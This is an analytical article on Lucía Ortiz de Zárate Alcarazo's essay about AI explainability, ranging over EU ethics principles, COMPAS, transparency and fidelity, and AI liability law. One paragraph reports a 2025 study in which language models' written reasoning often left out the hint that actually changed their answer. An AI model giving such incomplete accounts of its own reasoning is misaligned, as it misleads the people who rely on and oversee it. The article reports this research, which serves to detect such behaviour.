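# Lucía Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo on the explainability of artificial intelligence

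## The essay and the European ethical principles it starts from

*Explicabilidad (de la inteligencia artificial)* (2022) is an essay by the Spanish researcher Lucía Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo on the explainability of artificial intelligence (AI). Explainability (*explicabilidad*) means making an AI system's results, and the steps that lead to them, understandable to people. This is often difficult because many AI systems learn statistical patterns from large collections of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Even their builders may be unable to say in ordinary words why two people got different results. An explanation matters little when a system recommends films, but the person affected has good reason to ask for one when the system helps decide on a prison sentence, a visa or a public benefit.

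The essay's main claim is that explainability is a fundamental principle of AI ethics that supports the other principles, and that governments cannot answer for their use of AI without it. It appeared in *Eunomía. Revista en Cultura de la Legalidad*, a Spanish journal on legal culture (no. 22, April to September 2022, pp. 328-344). After an introduction on technology in the public sector, Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo sets out the ethical problems of AI and the European Union's response. She then asks what explainability is, why explanations matter, when someone must give them and what kinds there are. She draws on existing literature and reports no experiments.

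Ortiz de Zárate holds bachelor's degrees in physics and philosophy and master's degrees in astrophysics and in democracy and government, according to the Harvard Kennedy School's *Lucía Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo*, a profile from her time there as a visiting fellow. Science Media Centre España's *Lucía Ortiz de Zárate* lists her as a predoctoral researcher in the ethics and governance of AI at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid. It is unclear whether she still holds that post, since the Consorcio Madroño's *Ortiz De Zarate Alcarazo, Lucia*, a research-portal entry last updated in September 2025, gives a university address but no job title. It also lists her later articles, all from 2023, on gender bias in AI, the use of AI to nudge people's behavior, and AI ethics more broadly.

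### Algorithmic governance and its risks

The essay focuses mainly on government. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo describes a shift toward "gobernanza algorítmica" (algorithmic governance), in which algorithms mediate between citizens and public administrations, process paperwork, deliver services, and advise on decisions or make them. Advocates expect more efficient and more personal services, and most OECD countries already have plans to promote such technologies. She thinks Europe, the United States and China are heading this way.

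The first risk she lists is bias, which she traces to unrepresentative data and the design of the algorithm. Her clearest example is a recruitment system that Amazon started in 2014. Most of the people the company had previously hired for the posts were men, and the system learned to give lower marks to résumés that mentioned women. She also worries about privacy, because AI needs large amounts of data and organizations increasingly ask for intimate details. Another risk is "technological determinism", by which she means that algorithmic recommendations may narrow people's choices without their noticing. This is more specific than the term's usual meaning, the view that technology drives social change. Opacity, the difficulty of seeing into the data and the algorithm, makes all these risks worse. It also weakens accountability, because it is hard to tell who or what went wrong.

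### The Loomis case

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo uses the Loomis case to illustrate racial bias. She writes that a court sentenced a Black man on the basis of estimates from an AI called COMPAS, and that years later it emerged that race was one of the program's variables. According to her, COMPAS had "learned" to connect race with crime because its data included more Black men than white men with convictions, and the Black men had longer sentences. She cites a 2020 article in the newspaper *El País*. The legal record and the best-known study of COMPAS do not support this account.

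COMPAS is a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. It draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview, and compares the person with a similar group. As the Wisconsin Supreme Court recounted in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision in ruling out probation, and later explained that the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

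Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because he could not check its accuracy while Northpointe kept its method secret, because it denied him an individualized sentence, and because it took gender into account. He did not raise race as a ground, and the court's statement of the facts does not give his race. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because other factors independently supported it and the score had not been decisive. However, the court required future scores to carry warnings about the tool's limitations, as the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016).

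The evidence on race comes from a separate investigation earlier that year, ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. Its reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Northpointe derives the scores from 137 questions, and race is not one of them. The errors still fell unequally:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
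|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Northpointe disputed the analysis, but its co-founder Tim Brennan acknowledged to ProPublica that it is hard to build such a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that the score is less accurate without them.

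Her example therefore needs correcting. COMPAS did not take race as an input, although other inputs may have acted as proxies for it, and the study that found racial disparities examined defendants in Florida, not Loomis. Her broader worry about bias still holds, and in one way the problem is worse than she describes, because deleting a variable would not fix it. The case also illustrates explainability, her main subject, better than it illustrates bias, because Loomis's complaint was largely about secrecy. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

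### The four European principles

The European response that she takes as her starting point is a framework for "trustworthy AI". The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that advised the European Commission, presented it on April 8, 2019, after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, in both the technical and the social sense. The ethical part rests on four principles, which Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo explains as follows:

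- Respect for human autonomy rules out AI that manipulates or coerces people, especially when they are unaware of it.
- Prevention of harm covers physical and moral harm. She takes it to imply a ban on autonomous weapons and strong protection of personal data.
- Fairness has a substantive side, which concerns the just distribution of benefits and costs and the absence of discrimination, and a procedural side, which concerns the possibility of reviewing a decision that has gone wrong.
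- Explicability, the fourth, is the English name for the principle she calls *explicabilidad*. She treats it as the same thing as explainability.

She credits these principles to the EU, but her bibliography lists a Commission communication instead of the guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), the expert group drafted the guidelines, and the communication refers to them. The guidelines are advisory and have no legal force of their own.

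She also remarks that the EU gives no precise definition of explicability. This is fair as a comment on the principle itself, which the experts set out as a list of duties: processes must be transparent, organizations must communicate openly what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions must be explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect. But she overlooks a later passage, where the guidelines turn the principles into seven practical requirements and the experts come closer to a definition. Under transparency, they describe explainability as the ability to explain both a system's technical processes and the human decisions connected with it, and they add that people should be able to understand and trace what the system decides.

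She also does not discuss what the guidelines say about "black box" systems, and this omission matters more to her argument. The experts accepted that people cannot always explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases they asked for other measures, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about the system's capabilities, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. In their view, how much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of an error would be. So an organization could comply with the principle without being able to explain each decision.

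The idea of explicability as a separate principle comes from AI4People, an ethical framework that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues published in 2018. They took four principles from bioethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and added explicability, which combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). A comparison by the CHARLIE project shows that the expert group's list dropped beneficence as a separate principle. Floridi and colleagues treated explicability as the principle that enables the other four, since people can only judge whether a system does good or harm, for instance, if they understand what it is doing. Ortiz de Zárate's conclusion is very close to theirs, although she does not cite the paper.

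### The rank of explicability

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo makes two claims about how the principles rank, and they seem inconsistent. Early on she calls fairness probably the broadest and most essential principle, since "todos los demás se engloban en este" (all the others fall within it). In her conclusion, she calls explicability an essential principle "sobre el que se sostienen el resto" (on which the rest stand). The expert group expressly set no hierarchy among the four principles and acknowledged that they can conflict.

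Part of the difficulty comes from translation. She calls fairness *justicia*, whereas the Universidad de los Andes' *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (Guía Ética para una IA Fiable)*, a Spanish summary of the guidelines, uses *equidad*. Justice more plausibly includes autonomy and the prevention of harm than equity does.

Even so, the two claims are compatible if explicability is a means to fairness, since it can be one of the principles and also support the others. The guidelines give this reading some support, because the experts wrote in their discussion of procedural fairness that people can contest a decision effectively only if the process behind it is explicable.

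Ortiz de Zárate writes that it would be difficult to conceive of AI that is just, harmless or respectful of autonomy without a prior guarantee of explainability. This seems right for procedural fairness, since a person cannot properly contest a decision whose grounds nobody can state, but it is too strong for substantive fairness. ProPublica never saw the COMPAS formula, yet it found unequal errors by comparing scores with what people later did. Without the formula, it could not establish the cause. Outsiders can therefore detect some injustices in an opaque system, though they may not be able to repair them. She also accepts that explanations are costly and that not every AI system has to be explainable, which counts against a strict reading of her claim. If the other principles could not be met without explainability, every unexplained system would violate them, however trivial its use.

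Explainability is not sufficient for justice. If Amazon had published a complete and accurate account of how its recruitment system marked women down, applicants would have understood the system, but it would still have discriminated. The COMPAS dispute is a subtler example. ProPublica found that the program erred about equally often for Black and white defendants, but in different directions. Even with full knowledge of the formula, someone would still have to decide whether fairness requires equal error overall or equal error of each kind. The philosopher Domingo García-Marzá also looks beyond explanation in *Ética digital discursiva*, where he develops a dialogue-based digital ethics from a critical reading of the 2019 guidelines. The subtitle describes a move "from explicability to participation".

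Ortiz de Zárate does not rank principles or mention explicability in her later work *Una ética para la inteligencia artificial* (2023), whose subtitle names freedom, feminism and ecologism. She objects to debates that treat the adoption of AI as inevitable and the technology as neutral. The 2022 essay attributes bias to data and design, but here she attributes it to a male-centered and white way of doing science. Her goal is still a just society, and she now wants to question the whole AI project as well as correct its datasets.

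Explaining how algorithms work would not fix several of the harms in the 2023 article. European data centers used 2.7% of the EU's electricity in 2018, and making their algorithms intelligible would not reduce that consumption. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo also draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. On this view, a slave whose kind master allows everything is still not free. She argues that citizens are in a similar position toward the companies that hold their data, even when those companies leave them alone. The companies could explain every decision and still dominate citizens in this sense.

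## Explainability, interpretability and transparency: her distinctions and their reception in Spanish

Researchers do not agree on what explainability means. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo considers this a serious obstacle, because scientists need shared basic concepts to build on each other's work. Much of the confusion comes from related terms, such as interpretability, comprehensibility, intelligibility, legibility and transparency, which some authors use interchangeably and others distinguish. If "explainable" means only "understandable", a public agency could meet its duty to explain a decision with an account that is clear but untrue.

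### Rival definitions and the fidelity condition

Many authors treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo takes their shared meaning from a 2017 definition by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim: the ability to explain or present AI systems in terms that people can understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim were defining interpretability, but she applies the definition to both words. She adds that Cabitza and colleagues (2019) and Lou and colleagues (2013) also treat comprehensibility, intelligibility and legibility as equivalents.

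Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek distinguish interpretability from explainability in their 2021 survey of explainable AI in health care. As she presents their view, a system is interpretable if people can understand it. For it to be explainable, the explanation must also correspond to the reality it is meant to explain, a condition called fidelity.

Suppose that Amazon's recruitment system, which marked down résumés that mentioned women, had sent a rejected applicant a note that gave her lack of programming experience as the reason. Anyone could understand the note, but it would be wrong if her mark fell because her résumé mentioned a women's sports team. A definition that equates explainability with interpretability doesn't rule out such a note, whereas Markus and colleagues would have to reject it.

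The example also shows that the word "reality" is ambiguous. The applicant might really have little programming experience, in which case the note would be true of her but wrong about why the system marked her down. Fidelity is useful as a safeguard only if the explanation is faithful to the system.

Language models are a real case of the same problem, since many write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text matches what produced the answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek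 R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures do not describe current ones. The experiment shows that a readable account can leave out a cause of the answer, and that researchers can detect such omissions by changing the input and watching the result.

In *Inteligencia artificial, opacidad algorítmica y decisiones judiciales*, the legal scholars Ravelo Franco, Sarmiento Erazo and Sanabria Moyano (2026) propose a moratorium on AI in judicial decisions, partly because, they argue, even the most advanced explanation techniques produce idealized models that do not faithfully reproduce a system's causal mechanisms. They also cite the philosophers Knoks and Raleigh, who warn that current methods can create a false appearance of intelligibility, with no verifiable link to the original system. An idealized model can still be useful, but a defendant who wants to challenge a ruling needs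 to know where it departs from the system.

Other definitions differ from the ones in her essay. The constitutional lawyer Cotino Hueso, in *Transparencia y explicabilidad de la inteligencia artificial y “compañía”* (2022), reports that a March 2022 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, used explainability for an account of the mechanisms behind an algorithm, and interpretability for what the output means given the system's purpose. He also follows the legal scholar Gutiérrez David, for whom interpretability is the goal and explanations are the means. Interpretability is therefore a component of explainability for Markus and colleagues, a separate property for NIST and the final aim for Gutiérrez David, so authors who call a system "interpretable" may mean quite different things.

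Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo looks for what the definitions she reviews share instead of choosing one. She finds it in the need to make AI systems understandable by conveying "la racionalidad o criterios detrás de una decisión" (the rationale or criteria behind a decision). This is a sensible common core, but it does not settle the question of fidelity, or how closely an explanation must match the way the system really works. Later in her essay she calls this match precision and treats it as a matter of degree, accepting that a somewhat vague account of a whole system may sometimes serve better than a precise account of one part. A vague account need not be false, however, and she sets no minimum precision below which an account stops being an explanation.

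### Transparency as a necessary condition

Transparency has a narrower meaning in her essay than in most public debate. It is the ability to make the components of an AI system visible, whether or not anyone understands them. She argues for its place as follows:

1. People need to understand the criteria behind a decision.
2. To give them this understanding, someone has to translate from computational language into human language.
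3. The translator can only do so if the data, the algorithms and all the steps that led to the result are visible.
4. Transparency is therefore necessary for explainability. It is not sufficient, because the translation remains to be done.

The claim that transparency is not sufficient has wide support. Cotino Hueso cites NIST's warning that transparency does not guarantee explainability, especially when the user does not understand the technical principles. Cotino Hueso also cites the Dutch government, which observed that even experts may struggle to gain enough insight from the technical details and concluded that explainability is often more important than transparency. Ravelo Franco and colleagues report a scholarly consensus that explainability is not the same as full transparency. However, they searched for articles that mention Jenna Burrell, a leading author on algorithmic opacity,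 so the consensus covers only one strand of the literature.

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo makes an exception that she does not reconcile with this argument. She writes that for experts the explanation can be the program's code, with no filter or interpretation, which would make transparency sufficient for some audiences. This is plausible for a short list of rules written by hand, but much less so for a deep neural network, in which the link between input and output emerges from millions of numerical adjustments made during training. An expert can read the code that trains such a network and still not know why it rejected a particular person. Her claim that transparency is insufficient is therefore stronger than her exception suggests.

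The claim that transparency is necessary is harder to defend, because she also endorses counterfactual explanations. These describe what would have had to be different for the decision to change, such as a higher income for someone refused a loan. She takes them from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*.

Their method looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would produce the desired result. If x is the person's data, f the model and y′ the desired result, the task is to find altered data x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

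λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's result for the altered data is from the desired one, and λ sets how much weight this distance gets. The second term, d, measures how far the altered data are from the original. The only part of the model that appears in the sum is its output, f(x′). Someone must be able to run the model many times, but nobody has to examine its components, and the person who receives the explanation sees none of them. Cotino Hueso describes other techniques of this sort, called "agnostic" methods, which analyze inputs and results without access to a model's internal operations and work with any machine-learning model.

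A defender of her argument could reply that such explanations are only partial. Suppose the rejected applicant learns that she would have passed with two more years of experience. This could be true because the extra experience would have outweighed the penalty for mentioning women, yet she would still know nothing about the penalty. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and the organization can choose to give the least embarrassing one. Judged by the first step of the argument, the explanation is incomplete because it tells her one way to change the result but not the criteria.

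This is a good reason not to rely on counterfactuals alone, but it does not support the necessity claim as Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo states it, because she accepts partial explanations. She distinguishes "local" explanations, which cover part of a system, from complete ones, and thinks local ones are sometimes the best option. Outsiders can also test many counterfactuals. If investigators could submit pairs of résumés that were identical except for a mention of women, they would find the penalty without seeing any code, though they could not rule out other penalties in cases they had not tried.

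The claim holds in a narrower form. One can explain what would change a result without making the components visible, but someone must examine them to explain how they produced it. A government that buys a closed commercial system could therefore offer citizens the first kind of explanation, but it would need the vendor to open the system to trace a fault to the data or the algorithm. Even the first kind, a counterfactual explanation, requires some access, since a citizen cannot confirm it without a way to run the altered case. An independent auditor with permission to query the system could do this, which requires much less than making everything visible.

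### The UNESCO definition

Since the field has no agreed definition, Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo adopts UNESCO's because, she says, 193 states have endorsed it. However, her bibliography lists the first draft of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and her footnote quotes that draft in English. The states adopted the final text in November 2021, about a month before she submitted her essay.

In both versions, explainability means making the results of AI systems intelligible and providing insight into them. It also covers the input, output and behavior of each algorithmic building block, and how each contributes to the results. The versions differ in the sentence linking explainability to transparency. In the draft, outcomes and the sub-processes behind them "should be understandable and traceable". In the adopted Spanish text, which Cotino Hueso reproduces, they "deberían aspirar a ser comprensibles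 y trazables" (should aspire to be understandable and traceable). The states agreed to a weaker commitment than the one she quotes. A developer who tried and failed to make a neural network understandable could claim to have met the final wording, but not the draft wording.

Her translation also shifts the emphasis. Where the English draft has "outcomes and sub-processes", she writes "procesos y sub-procesos" (processes and sub-processes), so the requirement to understand applies to the inner workings and no longer to the results. This suits her argument about transparency, which is strongest for inner workings. It fits less well with the first sentence of the definition, which concerns results and which a counterfactual could partly satisfy.

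The adopted paragraph also contains a rule that would have helped her. When an application's impact on the end user is not temporary, easily reversible or low risk, a satisfactory explanation should accompany any decision that led to the action taken, so that the result counts as transparent. Here transparency results from explanation, whereas she argues that transparency has to come first. UNESCO evidently uses "transparency" more broadly than she does, so the definition she borrows supports her distinction less neatly than it appears to.

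Neither version explicitly requires fidelity. The second sentence could be read as implying it, since nobody understands how a component contributes to a result if the account of its contribution is wrong. Traceability also helps, because others can check an explanation against a record of the steps. But the opening sentence requires only that results be intelligible, and an explanation can satisfy its recipient without being true. An agency that adopted this definition would do well to explicitly add the condition from Markus and colleagues that the explanation must match what the system did.

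### Reception in Spanish

The journal *Eunomía*'s English-language page for the essay *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) listed 6,044 PDF downloads and 4,153 abstract views as of July 28, 2026. These figures do not indicate who read the essay or what they thought of it.

Cotino Hueso cites Ortiz de Zárate on the value of tracing causal chains when something goes wrong, on trust, and on the audiences for explanations and the kinds available. He also repeats her survey of the rival definitions and her claim that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. Most of this is accurate, but he loses her distinction between scientific explanations and explanations for citizens. She writes that scientific explanations should be as objective as possible and command some consensus, and that explanations for citizens fall between scientific and everyday language. He applies the first point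 to explanations in general and the second to all AI explanations, including those for experts.

His scheme differs from hers. He regards transparency as a broad, instrumental idea whose content depends on its purpose, and he places explainability under it, alongside traceability, auditability and the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The European expert group used the word in a similarly broad sense. This approach helps lawyers because it directs attention to who needs the information and why. He separates "internal" transparency, for the companies, auditors and authorities that handle a system, from "external" transparency, for the public and the people affected by its decisions. He also points out that affected people may need highly technical information to exercise their rights, so a simple summary is not always enough. He recommends presenting the information in layers,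 with a plain account on top and the detail beneath it.

Within this scheme he distinguishes models that are technically transparent, because people can interpret them by design, from opaque models that various techniques can make explainable. This contradicts her necessity claim. He also reports a view from draft work at ISO, the international standards body, that contradicts it: a desirable level of explainability is often possible without a high level of transparency. He presents this view immediately before hers without mentioning the conflict. The two views are compatible if ISO means explanations of results and she means explanations of inner workings, but neither he nor she makes that distinction.

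Blázquez Ruiz (2022), in *La paradoja de la transparencia en la IA*, uses the words more loosely. He writes of the principle of transparency "or" explainability in one place and names them as two principles in another. His article, which does not list her essay in its references, is mainly about an imbalance of power. Companies collect intimate data about people, but people cannot examine the companies' algorithms. This one-way visibility is the paradox of his title.

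He is less demanding than she is about what the principles require. He argues that neither transparency nor explainability necessarily means revealing the code or exhaustively analyzing the whole process. In his view, it is enough to give the reasons and criteria for a decision in reasonable terms and not to hide the steps behind it. This avoids the third step of her argument, at least for the public, though someone inside the organization would still need to know the steps behind the decision. He is also more pessimistic, writing that with deep neural networks it may be possible to know how the system works but not to explain a particular decision. This seems too strong, since counterfactuals address particular decisions while leaving the system's general workings obscure.

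The looser usage persists in work on her own subject, public administration. In *El problema de la interpretabilidad de la Inteligencia Artificial*, Alayón Miranda (2024) adopts Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability and uses "interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" interchangeably to describe a system. This is convenient as a contrast to "black box", but it would cause trouble in a law or a contract, because a supplier could publish its code and claim to have explained the system's decisions.

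González-Arencibia, Ordoñez-Erazo and González-Sanabria (2024), who work in Cuba and Colombia, define explainability even more broadly in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence as an Ethical Principle*. They write that explainability in the ethical sense requires a system to be able to explain its conclusions and not to be biased, discriminatory or unfair. This definition includes fairness, although an accurate explanation of a system like Amazon's would not make it fair. They reviewed 36 documents, all in English, from databases such as Google Scholar and the ACM Digital Library. That sample could not include Ortiz de Zárate's Spanish essay, so the review does not show how scholars have received it.

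Davis Ortiz and Breceda Pérez (2025), in *La explicabilidad de la IA (XAI) como imperativo categórico*, handle the same difficulty better by separating explanation, which covers how the system reached its result, from justification, which covers whether society should accept the reason for it. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo also writes of "justificativas" (justificatory) explanations, but she means explanations that state the criteria a system used, whether or not those criteria are good. A citizen who asks a public agency "why?" may want either answer, and an agency that only states its criteria has not yet justified them.

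## Accountability, legitimacy and the duty to explain

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo thinks governments will include explainability in their AI plans only if someone gives them good reasons to. Her main reason is accountability, the duty of those who hold power to inform people, justify their decisions and face consequences for them. She argues that society cannot make anyone answer for what an AI system did unless someone can explain how it happened.

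### The causal argument

Ortiz de Zárate argues that an explanation lets people trace the causal steps from a system's data to its result. She thinks this knowledge matters mainly when the result is wrong, because it shows which part failed. Engineers can then repair the data or the algorithm, and society can decide who is responsible in law, in politics or in public opinion.

Ortiz de Zárate connects explanation with democracy. She quotes the political scientist Andreas Schedler, who calls accountability "la antítesis del poder monolítico" (the antithesis of monolithic power) and holds that citizens have a right to information and those in power have a duty to disclose it. She concludes that accountability consists in justifying the exercise of power, and she regards it as the main way to contest official decisions. She has no separate theory of legitimacy, so she links explanation to legitimate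 government through accountability. If an agency refuses someone a benefit and cannot explain why, it has used its power without justifying it, even if the refusal is correct.

Apart from trust, Ortiz de Zárate gives three lesser reasons for explaining AI. People must understand a system's behavior to move it successfully to a new setting, citizens have a right to be informed, and nobody can judge whether a system is ethical without knowing how it works.

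She goes too far when she writes that the only way to correct a technical fault is to know the data, the algorithm and every step that led to the result. Engineers can sometimes correct a fault without knowing all of this, by restoring an earlier version of the system or retraining it on more examples of the cases it got wrong. They can then test whether the errors have gone. But if they don't know the cause, they can't be sure the fault won't reappear in cases they haven't tested.

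The argument also requires explanations to be accurate, because a clear but false one could send engineers to the wrong component and lead a court to blame the wrong company. Traceability may matter more here than explanation in the everyday sense. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo treats traceability as a requirement for explainability, but a detailed log can help a specialist find a fault even if nobody turns it into an explanation the public could follow.

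She acknowledges in her conclusion that the field lacks empirical evidence on how explainability relates to accountability. Her argument is therefore conceptual and depends heavily on an example.

### The self-driving car

Ortiz de Zárate gives the example of a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian. If the car was traveling at a proper speed and the pedestrian crossed where crossing was forbidden, she thinks the pedestrian is responsible, though even this case might need an investigation, since the car may have had time to brake. Responsibility is harder to assign if the pedestrian was on a crosswalk with a green light. She says the blame could then fall on the person inside the car, the engineers who designed it, the company that sold it, the government that allowed it on the road, or the car itself. She argues that accountability in such cases is viable only if the system is explainable,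 because investigators otherwise can't find the fault behind the fatal decision.

Suppose they do find it, and the car's records show that its software failed to recognize the pedestrian because its training images included very few people walking in low sunlight. The engineers now know what to fix, but any of the human candidates could still be responsible. The engineers chose the images, the company may have released the car knowing about the gap, the government may have approved it without adequate tests, and the passenger may have had a duty to watch the road. To decide among them, a court needs both the facts that the explanation supplies and rules about who owed which duty to whom.

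Even if investigators never find the fault, the law can still make someone pay. Under strict liability, someone who is harmed does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Legal systems have long used it for especially dangerous activities, such as nuclear power and aviation, and for defective products. Explaining the fault is therefore not always necessary for assigning legal responsibility, nor is it sufficient.

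### Liability without an explanation

In *La inteligencia artificial explicable como fundamento para su gobernanza*, the Chilean legal scholars Parra Sepúlveda and Concha Machuca (2025) argue that EU legislators have chosen to tolerate very opaque systems and to compensate for the opacity with rules of evidence. Their main example is Directive 2024/2853 on defective products, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

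Claimants must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. But a court will presume the defect in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm.

Once the defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the harm, if such defects typically cause that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

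The pedestrian's family could use the third presumption by showing that a car in normal use drove into someone who was crossing lawfully, which looks like an obvious malfunction. Unless the manufacturer rebutted the presumption, it would have to compensate them, without anyone having to reconstruct what the software did. So when accountability means compensation, Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo is wrong that it is viable only with explainability.

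Parra Sepúlveda and Concha Machuca call these rules a functional substitute for explainability, but consider them inadequate. They argue that the rules weaken the manufacturer's incentive to invest in explainable AI, since the specific cause of a failure no longer matters legally. They also expect the rules to work less well as systems become more autonomous and spread into sectors where mistakes have serious consequences, because it will be harder to tell who is responsible. They consider product liability a consumer regime designed for fairly simple problems. They want special liability rules for highly autonomous systems, and would allow high-risk systems on the market only if those systems reached a verifiable level of interpretability.

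The point about incentives is only partly convincing. A manufacturer that pays for every unexplained accident has a strong financial reason to find out what went wrong, and Parra Sepúlveda and Concha Machuca note that explainability can help it defend itself in court. But it has no comparable reason to share what it finds. It could quietly fix the software, compensate the family and disclose an explanation only when doing so cleared it of blame.

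A more serious limitation is that the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It helps the injured pedestrian but not the job applicant whom a biased system rejected. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, on liability for AI, that would have helped with claims about bias and privacy. It would have let claimants demand evidence about high-risk systems, and under certain conditions courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of political agreement. National courts may still treat a breach of the EU's AI Act as evidence of negligence, as Parra Sepúlveda and Concha Machuca point out, but EU law does not provide the presumption that the applicant would need. The substitute for explanation is therefore weakest in cases of bias, the first risk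 in Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo's essay.

Compensation is also only one part of accountability. The manufacturer could face a consequence by paying the pedestrian's family a large sum, without telling them why the car failed to stop or justifying anything. Schedler's definition, as she quotes it, is about information and justification between rulers and citizens, so a private car company is a poor test of it. A government that refuses someone a benefit cannot meet its duty with money alone, because it also has to show that it applied the law correctly. Her claim is much more plausible for this kind of accountability.

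Even here, the agency may be able to justify its decision without explaining the system. An official could set the algorithm's result aside, re-examine the file and give reasons for a new decision. This would protect the person who complained but do little for the thousands who did not, and it would not reveal whether the system was making the same mistake in all their cases. Someone would have to examine the system itself, or at least its results as a whole, to find that out.

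### When explanations are mandatory

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo does not think that people should receive an explanation for everything they fail to understand, because explanations take time and effort. She writes that explainability would be a legal requirement only in the eight high-risk areas listed in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. She adds that explanations could be useful elsewhere, especially when a public body first introduces AI.

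Ortiz de Zárate uses the self-driving car to show that some applications need a legal duty of explainability, but cars are not among the eight listed areas. The final Act leaves AI safety components in vehicles mainly to separate vehicle legislation, so neither of its two main provisions on explanation would help the pedestrian.

She also reads more into the proposal than it contained. Its transparency rule protected "users", meaning the organizations operating a system, not the people it affected. Legislators later added a right for affected people in Article 86 of the final AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. EU law now places three relevant duties on three different parties: under the Act, the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it; and under data protection law, the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data.

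| Rule | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, with instructions for use | December 2, 2027, for the listed high-risk areas; August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2, 2026 |
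| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | Person whose data it uses | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | May 25, 2018 |

Article 86 is narrower than her description in that it excludes critical infrastructure. It also applies only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Mendilibar Navarro (2025) observes in *La proyección del Reglamento de IA sobre la Administración Pública* that the article does not specify what the explanation must contain or how quickly the deployer must provide it. An agency could therefore answer in very general terms, or so late that the person struggles to use the answer in an appeal.

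The dates in the table come partly from the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties include Article 13, which was originally due to apply to the listed areas in August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so deployers now formally owe explanations more than a year before providers must give them systems whose output they can interpret.

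The right may still have almost no practical effect. The Omnibus also rewrote Article 111(2), under which the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new date only if the design later changes significantly. Deployers count as operators, so read literally, this exempts them from Article 86 for every system in the listed areas that is in use today. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even without a design change. If a public agency refuses someone a benefit with the help of an existing system, that person might therefore have to wait until then to rely on Article 86. Enforcement is also behind schedule. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, only a few member states had told the Commission by the summer of 2026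 which authority would serve as their main contact point.

The list of eight areas is less decisive than she suggests, however, because public bodies have other duties. Article 35.1 of Spain's Law 39/2015 already requires authorities to give reasons for many of their decisions, whether or not they use AI. Mendilibar Navarro regards explainability as indispensable for meeting this older duty. She criticizes the AI Act for putting public authorities under much the same rules as private companies, even though public authorities exercise public power. In her view, a Spanish agency's duty to give reasons still applies when it uses a system that the AI Act does not classify as high-risk.

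### The right to explanation after C-203/22

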